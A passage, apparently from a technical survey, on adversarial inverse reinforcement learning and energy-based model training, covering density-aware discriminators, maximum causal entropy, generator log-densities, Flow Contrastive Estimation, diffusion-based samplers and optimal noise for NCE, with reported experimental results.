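Wulfmeier, Bloesch and colleagues (2024), in *Imitating Language via Scalable Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, fine-tuned T5 models on school mathematics problems and news summaries. They compared maximum likelihood with GAIL and with IQLearn, an inverse reinforcement learning method that has no discriminator. The inverse methods matched or exceeded maximum likelihood in task performance, with small but consistent gains, and produced more diverse outputs. Finn and colleagues had predicted better but less diverse samples, and only the improvement in quality occurred here.

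IQLearn performed best overall, but its loss makes this only indirect support for adversarial training. Wulfmeier and colleagues rewrite that loss as the ordinary likelihood loss plus a penalty that ties each token's log-probability to the change in the estimated value of the text so far. In its offline form, IQLearn learns from the demonstrations alone and never samples from the model. GAIL needed a likelihood-trained starting point on T5 and was very hard to stabilise on PaLM2, a larger family of models. For the smallest T5 model, a GAIL update took 451 milliseconds, plus 443 for sampling, compared with 189 for maximum likelihood.

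Training on the model's own samples improved IQLearn's diversity considerably but its accuracy very little. Wulfmeier and colleagues suggest this is because a model cannot take back a wrong token, so it has less opportunity to learn to recover than a robot that drifts off course. This weakens the analogy with behavioural cloning for text.

More recent methods give the discriminator different tasks. *Escaping the Verifier* (2025) describes adversarial training for reasoning where no program can check the answers, while *Right in the Right Way* (2026) keeps a reward for correct answers and adds a discriminator for qualities that the check misses. In *Learning Reasoning Rewards from Expert Demonstrations with Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Fanconi, Astorga and van der Schaar (2025) compare their method, R-AIRL, directly with supervised fine-tuning. Their reward is log D − log(1 − D), the same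 combination as in L_G, but computed from an unconstrained discriminator.

R-AIRL did better than supervised fine-tuning in seven of nine combinations of model and dataset. That count uses the best of three reward spacings for each combination, which favors R-AIRL. With the 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model on school mathematics, R-AIRL solved 85.8% of problems at the first attempt, compared with 70.1% for supervised fine-tuning. With the Llama 3.1 model on MMLU-Pro, a set of difficult questions from many subjects, R-AIRL scored 43.3% and supervised fine-tuning scored 47.2%. Rewarding every token instead of only the last lowered R-AIRL's Qwen result from 85.8% to 38.4%.

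This is also not a clean test of the 2016 argument. Fanconi and colleagues count the model's own solutions as positive examples when the final answer matches the expert's, and they add corrupted expert solutions to the negatives. The discriminator therefore no longer estimates the ratio of expert to policy densities. Some of the gain may come from checking the answers in the model's own attempts, which supervised fine-tuning does not do.

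Wiliński, Liu and Nagpal (2026), in *Inverse RL Helps Align AI by Imitating Humans*, found that the number of demonstrations and the starting point matter. Their method, PARED, rewards a response by log D alone, with a penalty for moving away from the starting model. Its discriminator sees eight features, including length and another model's ratings of helpfulness and harmlessness. The figures are the percentage of decided comparisons in which a language-model judge preferred the trained model to the original:

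| Model and prompts | Demonstrations | Supervised fine-tuning | PARED alone | PARED after fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B, helpful and harmless dialogue | 4,000 | 79.0 | 72.1 | 85.8 |
| Qwen2.5-3B, helpful and harmless dialogue | 500 | 57.9 | 64.6 | 65.5 |
| Qwen2.5-3B, UltraFeedback | 4,000 | 56.1 | 71.7 | 66.6 |
| Gemma 3-4B, helpful and harmless dialogue | 4,000 | 50.1 | 51.7 | 61.8 |

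PARED after fine-tuning beat fine-tuning alone in every row, but PARED by itself did clearly worse than fine-tuning in the first. PARED also uses helpfulness and harmlessness ratings, which supervised fine-tuning does not. In the first setting, a policy trained directly on those ratings, without a discriminator, reached 72.4%, about the same as PARED alone. When the same training followed fine-tuning, it reached 73.8%, less than PARED after fine-tuning, so the learned reward did help in that case.

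The same experiments show how much the policy's update depends on refitting the discriminator as the policy changes. When Wiliński and colleagues froze the discriminator after its first fit, the fine-tuned Qwen model learned to write longer answers, which scored higher. Its average response grew from 574 to 1,480 tokens, although the demonstrations averaged 532, and its win rate was 58.1% instead of 85.8%. Refitting the discriminator on recent responses kept the average near 648 tokens.

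## When the generator's likelihood can be computed

The density-aware discriminator needs log q(τ) for every trajectory it classifies, including the demonstrations, so the generator must assign a density to trajectories it did not produce. For a policy in an environment, this requires only the probability that the policy assigns to each action in the trajectory.

### How the dynamics cancel

Let ρ(s₀) be the probability of the starting state and P(s′ | s, a) the probability that the environment moves from s to s′ after action a. The generator's density is

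q(τ) = ρ(s₀) Π_t π(a_t | s_t) P(s_{t+1} | s_t, a_t)

On a real robot, ρ and P are usually unknown. But the expert acted in the same environment, so the model can include the same two factors:

p_θ(τ) = (1/Z) ρ(s₀) Π_t P(s_{t+1} | s_t, a_t) · exp(−c_θ(τ))

They cancel in the ratio, and the discriminator's log-odds become

log p_θ(τ) − log q(τ) = −c_θ(τ) − log Z − Σ_t log π(a_t | s_t)

The discriminator, the importance weights and the generator's reward depend only on this ratio, so none of them requires a model of the dynamics. The cancellation fails if the demonstrations come from a system with different dynamics, such as a robot with heavier arms. The learned cost then includes the mismatch between the two sets of transition probabilities.

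### A gamble that the trajectory model gets wrong

Finn and colleagues note in a footnote that the formula p_θ = exp(−c_θ)/Z, which leaves out ρ and P, assumes deterministic dynamics. They add that the analysis "largely remains the same" for random dynamics, because the state probabilities do not depend on θ and so cancel out of all likelihood ratios. This is correct for computing the discriminator's output, but random dynamics change what the learned cost means.

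Suppose an agent makes a single choice between a sure reward of ln 4 and a gamble that pays 0 or ln 9 with equal chance. The trajectory model weights each result by its probability times exp(reward):

| | Sure reward | Gamble, loses | Gamble, wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward | ln 4 | 0 | ln 9 |
| Chance of this result after the action | 1 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| Weight | 4 | 0.5 | 4.5 |
| Probability under the trajectory model | 4/9 | 1/18 | 1/2 |
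| Probability under an entropy-regularised policy | 4/7 | 3/14 | 3/14 |

The weights add up to 9, so the model assigns probability 5/9 to gambling. It also assigns probability 9/10 to winning a gamble, although the real chance is one half. An entropy-regularised policy can't change the odds, so the gamble is worth its average reward, ½ ln 9 = ln 3, and the policy gambles with probability 3/(3 + 4) = 3/7.

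No policy can match the trajectory model here, because every policy wins only half its gambles. The 3/7 policy achieves the smallest possible KL(q ‖ p_θ), which is ln(9/7), or about 0.25, so more reinforcement learning cannot reduce it.

In *Reinforcement Learning and Control as Probabilistic Inference*, Levine (2018) traces the error to the assumption that the agent can influence the dynamics at a penalty, which is the same assumption as in the earlier risky shortcut example.

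Random starting states cause a similar error even when the dynamics are deterministic. If episodes start equally often in two states with partition functions of 1 and 9, the trajectory model gives the second a 90% probability of being the starting state. A separate normalising constant for each starting state would correct this.

### Maximum causal entropy

Ziebart's repair, published in 2010, is to maximise causal entropy, which counts only the randomness in the agent's choices:

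𝔼_π[−Σ_t log π(a_t | s_t)]

Each term depends only on what the agent knows when it acts. Maximum causal entropy IRL selects, among the policies that match the expert's average features, the one with the highest causal entropy. For a learned cost, the resulting policy is π(a | s) = exp(Q(s, a) − V(s)), where

Q(s, a) = −c_θ(s, a) + 𝔼[V(s′)] and V(s) = log Σ_a exp(Q(s, a))

The trajectory model would instead use log 𝔼[exp V(s′)], which gives most weight to the best outcomes. In the example, the gamble's value is then ln 5 instead of ln 3. With deterministic dynamics there is only one possible s′, so the two formulas agree.

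Levine shows that minimising KL(q ‖ p_θ) while keeping the true dynamics gives exactly this causal policy. The generator in GAN-GCL minimises the same divergence and cannot change the dynamics either, so its update is correct and the problem is in the update for the cost function.

If the expert follows the causal policy for the current cost, the log-odds should be

−c_θ(τ) − V(s₀) + Σ_t (𝔼[V(s_{t+1})] − V(s_{t+1})) − Σ_t log π(a_t | s_t)

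The first sum compares the value the agent could expect after each action with the value of the state it actually reached. Under deterministic dynamics this sum is zero, and V(s₀) is log Z for a fixed starting state. Under random dynamics the sum depends on both θ and the unknown dynamics. The discriminator has no separate term for it, so a flexible cost has to absorb it.

If the expert and the generator in the gamble both follow the 3/7 policy and the learned rewards are already correct, the causal gradient is zero. But the trajectory model's likelihood gradient with respect to the three costs is (0.127, 0.159, −0.286), so a descent step raises the cost of winning and lowers the cost of losing. Training converges to rewards of ln 4 for the sure option and ln 3 for the gamble, whether it wins or loses.

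Those rewards reproduce the expert's behaviour perfectly in the original environment. But if the chance of winning rose to 90%, a policy trained on them would still gamble 43% of the time, compared with 64% under the true rewards. So GAN-GCL can imitate the expert correctly in random environments and still learn the wrong reward.

Later papers do not always distinguish the two models. Fu and colleagues say they build on maximum causal entropy IRL, but their likelihood uses the trajectory model, including its dynamics factors. Kang, by contrast, distinguishes the trajectory model behind AIRL from a policy that accounts for the future consequences of its actions.

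### Which generators have a usable density

| Generator | Log-density of a given sample | Practical in the discriminator? |
|---|---|---|
| Gaussian policy, or a policy over discrete actions | Direct formula | Yes |
| Gaussian policy with squashed actions | Gaussian formula plus a correction | Yes, with care near the limits |
| Mixture of k past policies | Log of the average of k trajectory densities | Yes, at k times the work |
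| Autoregressive model | Sum of conditional log-probabilities | Yes |
| Normalizing flow | Log-density of the noise plus a correction | Yes |
| Deterministic policy | None | No |
| Ordinary GAN generator | No formula, and often no density | No |
| Diffusion or flow-matching policy | Numerical integration | Rarely |

For a Gaussian policy, a network outputs a mean μ_i for each component of the action, and the standard deviations σ_i are either learned constants or further outputs. The log-density is

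log π(a | s) = −Σ_i [(a_i − μ_i)²/(2σ_i²) + log σ_i + ½ log 2π]

Motors have limits, so many policies pass a Gaussian variable u through the tanh function, which keeps each component of the action between −1 and 1. Tanh compresses large values of u into a narrow range of actions and so raises the density there. With a = tanh(u), the corrected formula is

log π(a | s) = log N(u; μ, σ) − Σ_i log(1 − a_i²)

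where N is the Gaussian density. For u = 2, the action is 0.964 and the correction adds 2.65.

An error in log q goes directly into the learned cost. If a program reports log q′ instead of log q, a flexible discriminator still learns the correct log-odds, log p − log q, by changing the cost:

−c_θ = log p − log q + log q′ + constant

If the reported log-density is 2 too high for some trajectory, the learned reward is also 2 too high. This doesn't affect imitation as long as the policy's reward uses the same reported density, because the errors in the density and the learned reward cancel. For example, if a program leaves out the tanh correction, the policy can still learn correctly, but the learned reward for an action of 0.964 is 2.65 too low relative to an action of zero.

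To compute the density of a trajectory in its pool of old trajectories, GCL must average the past policies' densities for the whole trajectory. Suppose one policy always turned left, another always turned right, and each supplied half the pool. The two-step trajectory left–left then has probability 1/2. Averaging the action probabilities at each step, then multiplying across steps, would give 1/4. It would also give 1/4 to left–right, which neither policy ever produces.

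Finn and colleagues give autoregressive models as an example of generators with a computable density. These models, which include most language models, produce an object one part at a time, and the chain rule of probability gives its exact log-density. A normalizing flow, of which the tanh policy is a simple case, passes Gaussian noise through an invertible function. Running the function backwards finds the noise behind any given sample, and a determinant corrects for how much the function stretches or compresses space. Designers choose layers that make this determinant quick to compute.

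A deterministic policy puts all its probability on one action per state. With continuous actions, an expert's action almost never matches the policy's exactly, so q is zero on nearly every demonstration and D is one there whatever the cost. Adding Gaussian noise to the actions gives the policy a density. An ordinary GAN generator has a similar problem if it turns, say, 100 random numbers into an image with 3,072 values. The images it can produce take up zero volume in the space of all images, so it has no density in that space.

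### How a standard library supplies the log-probabilities

The imitation library is an open-source Python collection of imitation learning methods. Its implementation of *Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning (AIRL)* uses the single-step form of the discriminator, so it needs log π(a | s) for individual actions. It accepts only general actor-critic policies and policies for soft actor-critic (SAC), an algorithm with a built-in entropy bonus, and raises an error for any other policy. To compute the log-odds, it subtracts log π(a | s) from the reward network's output, and it raises an error if the log-probability is missing. Each batch contains one generated sample per expert sample, which gives the equal weighting that the 2016 proof requires.

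The policy classes come from Stable-Baselines3, a reinforcement learning library whose *Source code for stable_baselines3.common.distributions* contains the Gaussian and tanh formulas. When a squashed policy samples its own action, the code keeps u and can use it directly. For an expert's action, the code has to invert tanh. The inverse is infinite at the action limits, so the code first moves the action slightly inwards.

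In ordinary 32-bit arithmetic, an action of exactly 1 then corresponds to u ≈ 8.3. A policy with mean 0 and standard deviation 1 assigns this action a log-density of about −22. Demonstrations that push a motor to its limit can therefore be very easy to classify, even if the policy often takes nearly the same action.

The imitation code also departs from the 2016 generator loss by training the policy on the reward network's output without subtracting log π. The entropy bonus therefore has to come from the reinforcement learning algorithm, and the result matches the theory only if that bonus has a weight of one. SAC includes a bonus but usually adjusts its weight during training, and some other algorithms add none by default.

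### Policies without a cheap density

A diffusion policy turns random noise into an action through a series of small denoising steps. Flow-matching policies also start from noise, but follow a learned velocity field. Both can represent several distinct ways of doing a task, which a single Gaussian cannot. But computing a diffusion policy's log-density requires solving a differential equation and adding up correction terms along the whole path. According to *Generative Online Reinforcement Learning* (2025), this takes orders of magnitude more computation than the Gaussian formula and is numerically fragile.

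Several reinforcement learning methods approximate the density or avoid computing it. *Scalable Maximum Entropy Reinforcement Learning for Diffusion Policies via Adjoint Matching* (2026) describes MaxEntDP, which integrates numerically and generates 500 actions per state. Another method, DPPO, treats each denoising step as a separate action whose log-probability is easy to compute. *Diffusion Policy through Conditional Proximal Policy Optimization* (2026) restructures the policy so that training needs only a Gaussian log-likelihood.

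These methods train a policy on a known reward, so they mainly need to compute the likelihood of actions the policy generated. A density-aware discriminator also needs the policy's likelihood for the expert's actions. DPPO's step-by-step probabilities do not provide this likelihood directly, because a demonstration records only the final action, without any denoising steps.

*Loop-Free Inverse Reinforcement Learning via Sequential Value Recovery with Q-Score Matching* (2026) instead uses the gradient of the log-density with respect to the action, which diffusion training learns. The normalising constant does not depend on the action, so it drops out of this gradient. If the expert acts optimally with an entropy-type bonus, the gradient shows how Q changes with the action, but recovering the reward from Q takes further steps.

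Adversarial methods can also leave the generator's density out of the discriminator, as GAIL does. *FM-IRL* (Wan, Wu and colleagues, 2025) uses a flow-matching model as part of the discriminator and a small, simple network as the policy. The flow-matching model has one setting for expert data and another for the policy's data. For each state–action pair, the method computes D from the model's errors under the two settings. The reward, log D − log(1 − D), equals the error under the policy setting minus the error under the expert setting, so a pair that looks more like expert data gets a higher reward.

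Wan and colleagues chose this division because training a flow-matching policy through its repeated steps is unstable and slow. They report that, on six simulated tasks, their method generalises better and works better with imperfect demonstrations than a flow-matching policy trained only to copy the expert. As with GAIL, however, an optimal discriminator cannot train a new policy once the current one matches the expert.

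## Training energy-based models with a learned sampler

The density-aware GAN does not depend on its objects being trajectories. For images, an energy E_θ(x) replaces the cost, and a generator with a known density replaces the policy. The generator also takes over the work of Markov chain Monte Carlo, which needs many small random changes to reach an approximate sample, whereas a trained generator produces one in a single pass. The training loop is:

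1. Draw equal numbers of real and generated images, and compute log q(x) for all of them.
2. Give each image the log-odds −E_θ(x) − log Z − log q(x).
3. Take a gradient step on θ and log Z that lowers the cross-entropy loss.
4. Generate new images, and take a gradient step on the generator that lowers the average of E_θ(x) + log q(x).
5. Return to step 1.

Step 4 is easier for images than for robots. Many image generators are differentiable functions of random noise, so the energy's gradient can pass directly to the generator's weights. A robot's environment usually provides no such gradient, so reinforcement learning has to estimate it by trial and error. Finn and colleagues proposed the scheme as an alternative to Markov chains that needs less computation, but did not test it.

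### Learned samplers without a known density

Kim and Bengio had published a similar method earlier in 2016. Their generator was an ordinary network with no density formula, so they could not compute importance weights. The energy's update instead treats generated images as if they came from the model:

𝔼_p[∇E_θ(x)] − 𝔼_q[∇E_θ(x)]

This avoids estimating Z and gives the exact likelihood gradient if q equals p_θ. If q differs from p_θ, the gradient can have the wrong sign. In the earlier two-outcome example, the data have probabilities (0.8, 0.2), the generator has (0.9, 0.1), and both energies are 0. The exact gradient is (0.3, −0.3), but the unweighted one is (−0.1, 0.1), so a descent step makes the more common outcome less probable. The density-aware discriminator's gradient, (0.062, −0.062), is too small but has the right sign.

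The generator's side of the method also needs the density. Dai and Du derive the objective from an identity for the partition function, in which H(q) is the entropy of q:

log Z = max over q of { 𝔼_q[−E_θ(x)] + H(q) }

Maximum likelihood training then becomes a minimax game in which the energy function is trained to minimise 𝔼_p[E_θ] − 𝔼_q[E_θ] + H(q) and the generator is trained to maximise it. The entropy term H(q) again keeps the generator from collapsing, but computing it requires log q, so Kim and Bengio approximated it.

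Zhao, Mathieu and LeCun's energy-based GAN, also from 2016, uses neither Z nor the entropy. Its discriminator is an autoencoder, a network that compresses an image and reconstructs it, and the energy is the squared reconstruction error. The discriminator minimises

𝔼_p[E(x)] + 𝔼_q[max(0, m − E(x))]

so it lowers the energy of real images and raises that of generated ones up to a margin m. The generator only lowers the energy of its own samples.

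Once training succeeds, this energy need not reflect the density. At a single image, the loss is p(x)E + q(x)(m − E) for energies between 0 and m. The best energy is 0 where p(x) is larger than q(x) and m where it is smaller. Where the two are equal, every energy in that range gives the same loss, so a generator that matches the data leaves the energy undetermined everywhere.

### When the discriminator keeps the density

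That analysis of the margin loss comes from Dai, Almahairi and colleagues (2017), in *Calibrating Energy-Based Generative Adversarial Networks*. They asked what an adversarial game needs for its discriminator to retain density information. In an ordinary GAN, the discriminator supplies the generator's only training signal. If it still scored some images higher than others when q = p, the generator would move towards those images and away from the data. A stable match therefore requires a discriminator that gives every image the same score.

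Their remedy adds a second signal, a convex function K of the generator's distribution:

max over c, min over q of { 𝔼_q[c(x)] − 𝔼_p[c(x)] + K(q) }

Here c(x) acts as a Lagrange multiplier for the constraint q(x) = p(x). At the solution the two signals cancel, which fixes the discriminator up to a constant wherever data occur:

c(x) = −∂K/∂q(x), evaluated at q = p

The choice of K decides what the discriminator stores:

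| K(q) | Optimal c(x), up to a constant |
|---|---|
| Negative entropy, −H(q) | −log p(x) |
| Half the sum of squared probabilities | −p(x) |
| Constant | The same for all data |

With negative entropy, the cost c is the energy of the data distribution, as in maximum-entropy IRL. Where the data have zero probability, c may exceed the formula's value by any amount.

Adding an entropy bonus to an ordinary GAN does not have this effect. For a fixed generator, the bonus does not depend on the discriminator, so the best discriminator still depends only on p/q and is flat when q = p. The density-aware discriminator avoids the conflict differently, because its energy does not change when its output becomes flat.

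Dai and colleagues had no formula for log q, so they tried two approximations to the entropy. The first finds each sample's nearest neighbours in the batch and pushes the sample away from their average. It relies on ordinary distance between images, which means little in high dimensions. The second trains another network to recover the generator's input noise from its output. If many noise values led to the same image, the network could not tell which one produced it, so rewarding its accuracy keeps the samples spread out.

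On three two-dimensional datasets, all models produced good samples, but only those with an entropy term learned a useful energy. On a mixture with weights of 0.9 and 0.1, the version with the noise-recovery network wrongly gave the rarer group the lower energy, while the nearest-neighbour version ranked the groups correctly.

They then trained the nearest-neighbour version on images of the handwritten digit 1 and ranked 1,000 real and generated images by energy. Digits that resembled the average had the lowest energies, and strongly tilted or very thick digits had the highest. On CIFAR-10, the noise-recovery version raised the Inception score only slightly, from 6.74 to 7.07.

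| Method | Z | Generator's entropy | Discriminator at the optimum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Density-aware GAN | Learned as a bias | Exact, from log q | Energy |
| Kim and Bengio | Avoided by using unweighted samples | Approximated | Energy, if the approximation is good |
| Zhao and colleagues | Not used | Left out | Undetermined |
| Dai and colleagues | Avoided by using unweighted samples | Approximated in two ways | Energy, if the approximation is good |

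### Flow Contrastive Estimation

*Flow Contrastive Estimation of Energy-Based Models* (Gao, Nijkamp and colleagues, 2019) is the closest realisation of the 2016 proposal for images. It uses the density-aware discriminator with a convolutional network as the energy and Glow, a normalizing flow, as the generator. Gao and colleagues started from NCE, for which a flow trained by maximum likelihood is a natural choice of noise. But an energy model could still easily tell the flow's images from real ones, so they kept training the flow against the energy.

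Training alternates between the energy and the flow. The energy trains until the classifier's accuracy rises above 50%, and then the flow trains until the accuracy falls below 50%. For images, the flow starts from a Glow model trained by maximum likelihood, and its learning rate is 30 times smaller than the energy's.

The flow's objective differs from the one in the 2016 proof. Gao and colleagues train the flow to maximise the classifier's loss, which is the minimax loss, instead of the sum of the minimax and non-saturating losses. They also differentiate through the flow's density inside the classifier, so real images contribute to the flow's gradient:

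−𝔼_p[(1 − D(x)) ∇log q(x)]

This is the maximum-likelihood gradient with each image weighted by 1 − D. If the energy model matches the data, the whole update reduces the Jensen–Shannon divergence between the flow and the data. The flow is therefore penalised more for missing parts of the data than a generator that minimises KL(q ‖ p_θ) is. The experiments are good evidence about the density-aware discriminator but weaker evidence for Finn and colleagues' argument about mode-seeking.

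A 4-layer energy network fitted two-dimensional test distributions better than a 30-layer flow, whether the flow was trained by likelihood or adversarially. The energy fitted well even when the flow matched the distribution imperfectly. On a mixture of eight Gaussians, its log-density error was lower than that of an energy trained by NCE with fixed Gaussian noise. These results support the premise that an energy can be more flexible than a generator of similar or larger size.

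The image tests used house numbers (SVHN), CIFAR-10 and celebrity faces (CelebA), all at 32 by 32 pixels. Fréchet Inception distance (FID) compares the features of generated and real images. Lower scores are better for both FID and bits per dimension.

| Model | FID: SVHN, CIFAR-10, CelebA | Bits per dimension: SVHN, CIFAR-10, CelebA |
|---|---|---|
| Glow, maximum likelihood | 41.70, 45.99, 23.32 | 2.17, 3.35, 3.49 |
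| Glow, trained with the energy | 20.19, 37.30, 12.21 | 2.25, 3.45, 3.54 |
| Energy model | Not reported | 2.15, 3.27, 3.40 |
| DCGAN, an ordinary GAN | 21.40, 37.70, 12.50 | No density |

Joint training roughly halved the FID of Gao and colleagues' flow on two datasets and worsened its likelihood by at most 0.10 bits per dimension. Adversarial training therefore need not ruin a generator's density, although it did in Grover and colleagues' Wasserstein experiments. The discriminator may only partly explain the small loss in likelihood, since the flow started from the likelihood solution and moved away from it slowly.

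The energy model's own likelihoods are less certain, because they use the learned Z. On CIFAR-10 its advantage over likelihood-trained Glow is 0.08 bits per dimension, or about 246 bits per image of 3,072 dimensions. If the estimate of log₂ Z were too low by that amount, the model would have no real advantage. Gao and colleagues also advise caution about these figures.

Two further tests on SVHN did not depend on Z. In the first, a simple classifier learned from 1,000 labelled images, using features from the trained energy network. Its error was 27.1%, compared with 45.0% using features from Kim and Bengio's method and 38.6% using DCGAN features. All three methods used the same network structure.

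The second test trained a separate energy function for each digit, using 1,000 labelled images and many unlabelled ones. The error was 8.50% after training against a fixed flow and 6.35% after joint training. The joint phase followed the fixed one, so some of the improvement may have come from longer training.

### Approximating the missing entropy

A flow provides an exact entropy, but its design is restricted because it must be invertible. Other methods keep ordinary generators and improve the approximation of the entropy. Kumar and colleagues' *Maximum Entropy Generators for Energy-Based Models* (2019) uses the mutual information between the generator's noise z and its output x. If z almost determines x, the entropy of x is this mutual information plus a small fixed amount. A second discriminator estimates the mutual information by distinguishing true pairs of z and x from shuffled pairs.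 Grathwohl and colleagues' *No MCMC for Me* (2020) approximates the gradient of the entropy by variational inference and penalizes large gradients of the energy.

Both methods use the game derived from the identity for log Z. Geng, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring bidirectional bounds for minimax-training of Energy-based models*, argue that the game itself is a cause of instability. For any generator, the game's value is a lower bound on the negative log-likelihood, with a gap of KL(q ‖ p_θ). Minimising this bound can widen the gap instead of reducing the negative log-likelihood.

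In the two-outcome example, if the generator stays at (0.9, 0.1), the second energy stays at 0 and the first energy rises to a, the lower bound is 0.325 − 0.1a, which falls without limit as a grows. At a = 100 the bound is about −9.7, while the true negative log-likelihood is 80. A generator that responded quickly would stop this by shifting probability to the second outcome, but one that is slow or too limited might not. In Geng and colleagues' test on toy data, the energy of the training data drifted towards minus infinity. When they fixed the energy at the correct answer and trained only the generator, it still missed some modes, so the gap did not close.

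Geng and colleagues still train the generator on the lower bound, but they train the energy by minimising an upper bound. The upper bound adds an estimate of the largest possible gap. One version penalises the size of ∇E_θ(x) + ∇log q(x), where the gradients are with respect to the image. This sum is zero when q = p_θ. The penalty resembles the gradient penalties that many GANs use to stabilise training, so the derivation partly justifies those penalties in terms of likelihood. The other version compares q and p_θ after adding increasing amounts of noise.

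They paired each upper bound with two estimates of the entropy: the mutual information used by Kumar and colleagues, and a bound from the smallest singular value of the generator's Jacobian, which measures how much the generator stretches its input noise. The last column below tests the energy directly by giving the probability that a model trained on CIFAR-10 assigns a lower energy to a CIFAR-10 image than to a picture of a house number. Random guessing would give 0.5.

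| Method | CIFAR-10 FID | CelebA FID | Detection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wasserstein GAN with gradient penalty | 29.31 | 8.59 | 0.80 |
| Maximum entropy generators | 34.55 | 8.52 | 0.79 |
| *No MCMC for Me*, rerun | 66.38 | Not reported | 0.62 |
| Lower bound with an ordinary gradient penalty | 35.42 | 10.72 | 0.66 |
| Singular-value bound and gradient upper bound | 28.63 | 8.39 | 0.88 |
| Mutual information and noise-based upper bound | 30.37 | 14.79 | 0.53 |

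Geng and colleagues could not reproduce the published results of *No MCMC for Me*, so its row is weak evidence about the method. The upper bounds gave better CIFAR-10 samples than the ordinary penalty, but the Wasserstein GAN, which has no entropy term, did almost as well as the best combination. The detection results are inconsistent. The singular-value method did best here, but its score fell to 0.53 for distinguishing anime faces from bedrooms, where the mutual-information method scored 0.84.

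The singular-value method also departs from the theory in practice. In theory the entropy has a weight of 1, but the method achieved its FID of 28.63 with a weight of 0.0001, and a weight of 1 worsened the FID to 45.08. With a weight λ other than 1, the generator's target is proportional to exp(−E/λ) instead of exp(−E), so the generator is no longer a sampler for the energy model whose likelihood the method is meant to maximise. At λ = 0.0001, an energy difference of 0.001 makes the lower-energy image about 22,000 times more probable than the other under this target.

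### A diffusion model as the sampler

Yoon, Hwang and colleagues (2024), in *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning of Diffusion Models with Energy-Based Models*, apply the same game to image generators that remove noise in steps. Ordinary diffusion training resembles behavioural cloning, because the network learns to imitate each step of a fixed path between noise and data. Cutting the number of steps from 1,000 to 10 takes the generator into states it wasn't trained on, and its images deteriorate. Their method, DxMI, treats the denoising steps as actions and the final image's negative energy as the reward. It trains the short sequence to produce good images without having to follow a fixed path.

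The energy uses the unweighted update, which avoids the slow calculation of a diffusion model's density, plus a penalty on large energies. The sampler's update still needs an entropy, so Yoon and colleagues replace KL(q ‖ p_θ) for the final image with an upper bound that compares whole denoising paths. Each step adds Gaussian noise of known size, so the step's entropy has a simple formula. A value network estimates the future cost from each partly denoised image, so the method can train one step at a time without backpropagating through the whole sequence.

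A temperature τ sets the weight of the entropy term. Yoon and colleagues define the model as exp(−E/τ)/Z, which keeps the sampler's target consistent with the energy model at any τ above zero. They also trained versions with τ = 0, which removes the entropy term and a related penalty on large steps. The first three rows give FID, where lower is better. The last row gives the average score, from 0 to 100, for detecting defects in photographs of manufactured objects, where higher is better.

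| Task | Before DxMI | DxMI | DxMI with τ = 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 10 steps | 35.85 | 3.19 | 3.77 |
| ImageNet at 64 by 64, 10 steps | 50.27 | 2.68 | 2.72 |
| ImageNet at 64 by 64, 4 steps | 82.95 | 3.21 | 3.65 |
| Defect detection | Not applicable | 97.0 | 67.9 |

On CIFAR-10, the model trained with DxMI matched in ten steps the FID of 3.21 that the original model reached in 1,000. An earlier IRL method that started from the same checkpoint reached 4.82. The entropy contributed little to image quality. Replacing the theoretical cost of each step with a fixed schedule when training the value network mattered more, since FID was 5.18 without this change.

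The entropy term was essential for learning a good energy. In the defect task, the energy was an autoencoder's reconstruction error, as in Zhao and colleagues' work. With the entropy term, it scored slightly above UniAD, a specialised method that scored 96.5. Without the term, it scored far worse. Yoon and colleagues explain that a sampler without the entropy term stays in a few low-energy regions and never exposes the energy model's errors elsewhere. This agrees with Dai and colleagues' two-dimensional tests, in which samples could be good whether the energy was flat or informative.

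### How the methods differ in their negative samples

In their November 2026 survey, Dai and Du classify most methods of training an energy function according to their negative samples, which are the samples whose energy the method raises. Every method in the table lowers the energy of data. A method follows the likelihood gradient exactly when its negative samples have the distribution p_θ.

| Training method | Negative samples | Source of error |
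|---|---|---|
| Maximum likelihood with Markov chains | Samples from the model | Chains that stop too early |
| NCE | Data and noise, weighted by D | Exact only when the model matches the data |
| Ranking NCE | One data point and several noise samples, with importance weights | Too few or poorly chosen noise samples |
| Adversarial training with entropy | Samples from a trained generator | A generator that lags behind the energy |

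Ranking NCE trains the model to pick out the one real sample in a group. The partition function Z appears in every score and cancels, so the model doesn't have to learn a bias term, but the method still requires the noise density.

The density-aware GAN combines the methods in two rows, training its energy by NCE and its generator as in the last row. Dai and Du likewise see two uses for a normalizing flow, as a sampler whose entropy can be computed exactly and as the noise distribution for NCE, and cite Flow Contrastive Estimation for the second. They also note that a flow's input noise must have as many dimensions as its output, and that a flow needs very steep transformations to turn a single-peaked Gaussian into well-separated groups.

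Diffusion models now offer a way to learn an energy without an adversary. Dai and Du show that a network trained to remove noise learns the gradient of an energy at each noise level, so training requires neither Z nor a generator's entropy. In Geng and colleagues' comparison, a standard diffusion model had an FID of 7.76 on CIFAR-10, far lower than any adversarial energy model's, though its network was much larger.

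### The best noise is not a copy of the data

Training drives the generator towards the data, although a copy of the data is not the noise that gives NCE the most accurate parameters. Chehab and colleagues derived a formula for the noise with the lowest mean squared error in two cases, when the noise is already close to the data and when there are many noise samples per data sample:

q*(x) ∝ p(x) · ‖I⁻¹ g(x)‖

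where g(x) is the gradient of log p(x) with respect to the parameters, and I is the Fisher information, the average of g(x)g(x)ᵀ over the data. The formula puts more noise where a small change in the parameters would change the density most.

For the mean μ of a Gaussian, q* is proportional to p(x)|x − μ|. It has a peak on each side of the mean and is zero at the mean, where a small shift of the curve hardly changes its height. For the variance, q* is zero one standard deviation from the mean. Neither distribution is Gaussian. Chehab and colleagues conjecture that when noise samples are very scarce, the best noise concentrates on isolated points. For the mean of a Gaussian with variance 1, all the noise would be at a single point √2 away from the mean. This contradicts the requirement that noise cover the data, and they regard the result as a first-order approximation.

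Using q* brings little gain when there are many noise samples per data sample. If the noise has the same distribution as the data, it adds a relative error of 1/ν, where ν is the number of noise samples per data sample. For large ν, q* reduces this to about 0.64/ν for a Gaussian mean and 0.47/ν for a variance. At ν = 10, the total error falls by about 3% for the mean and 5% for the variance. The analysis assumes a normalised model, whereas training an energy-based model also requires learning Z.

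For a neural energy, q* is an impractical target because it depends on the unknown data density and on the gradient for every weight in the network. It would also make a poor image generator, since it can avoid the most typical examples, as it does at the peak of the Gaussian. Matching the data is therefore still a sensible goal for a user who wants both an energy and a sampler, but a user who wants only the energy has less reason to train the generator until it matches perfectly.

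## From whole trajectories to single steps

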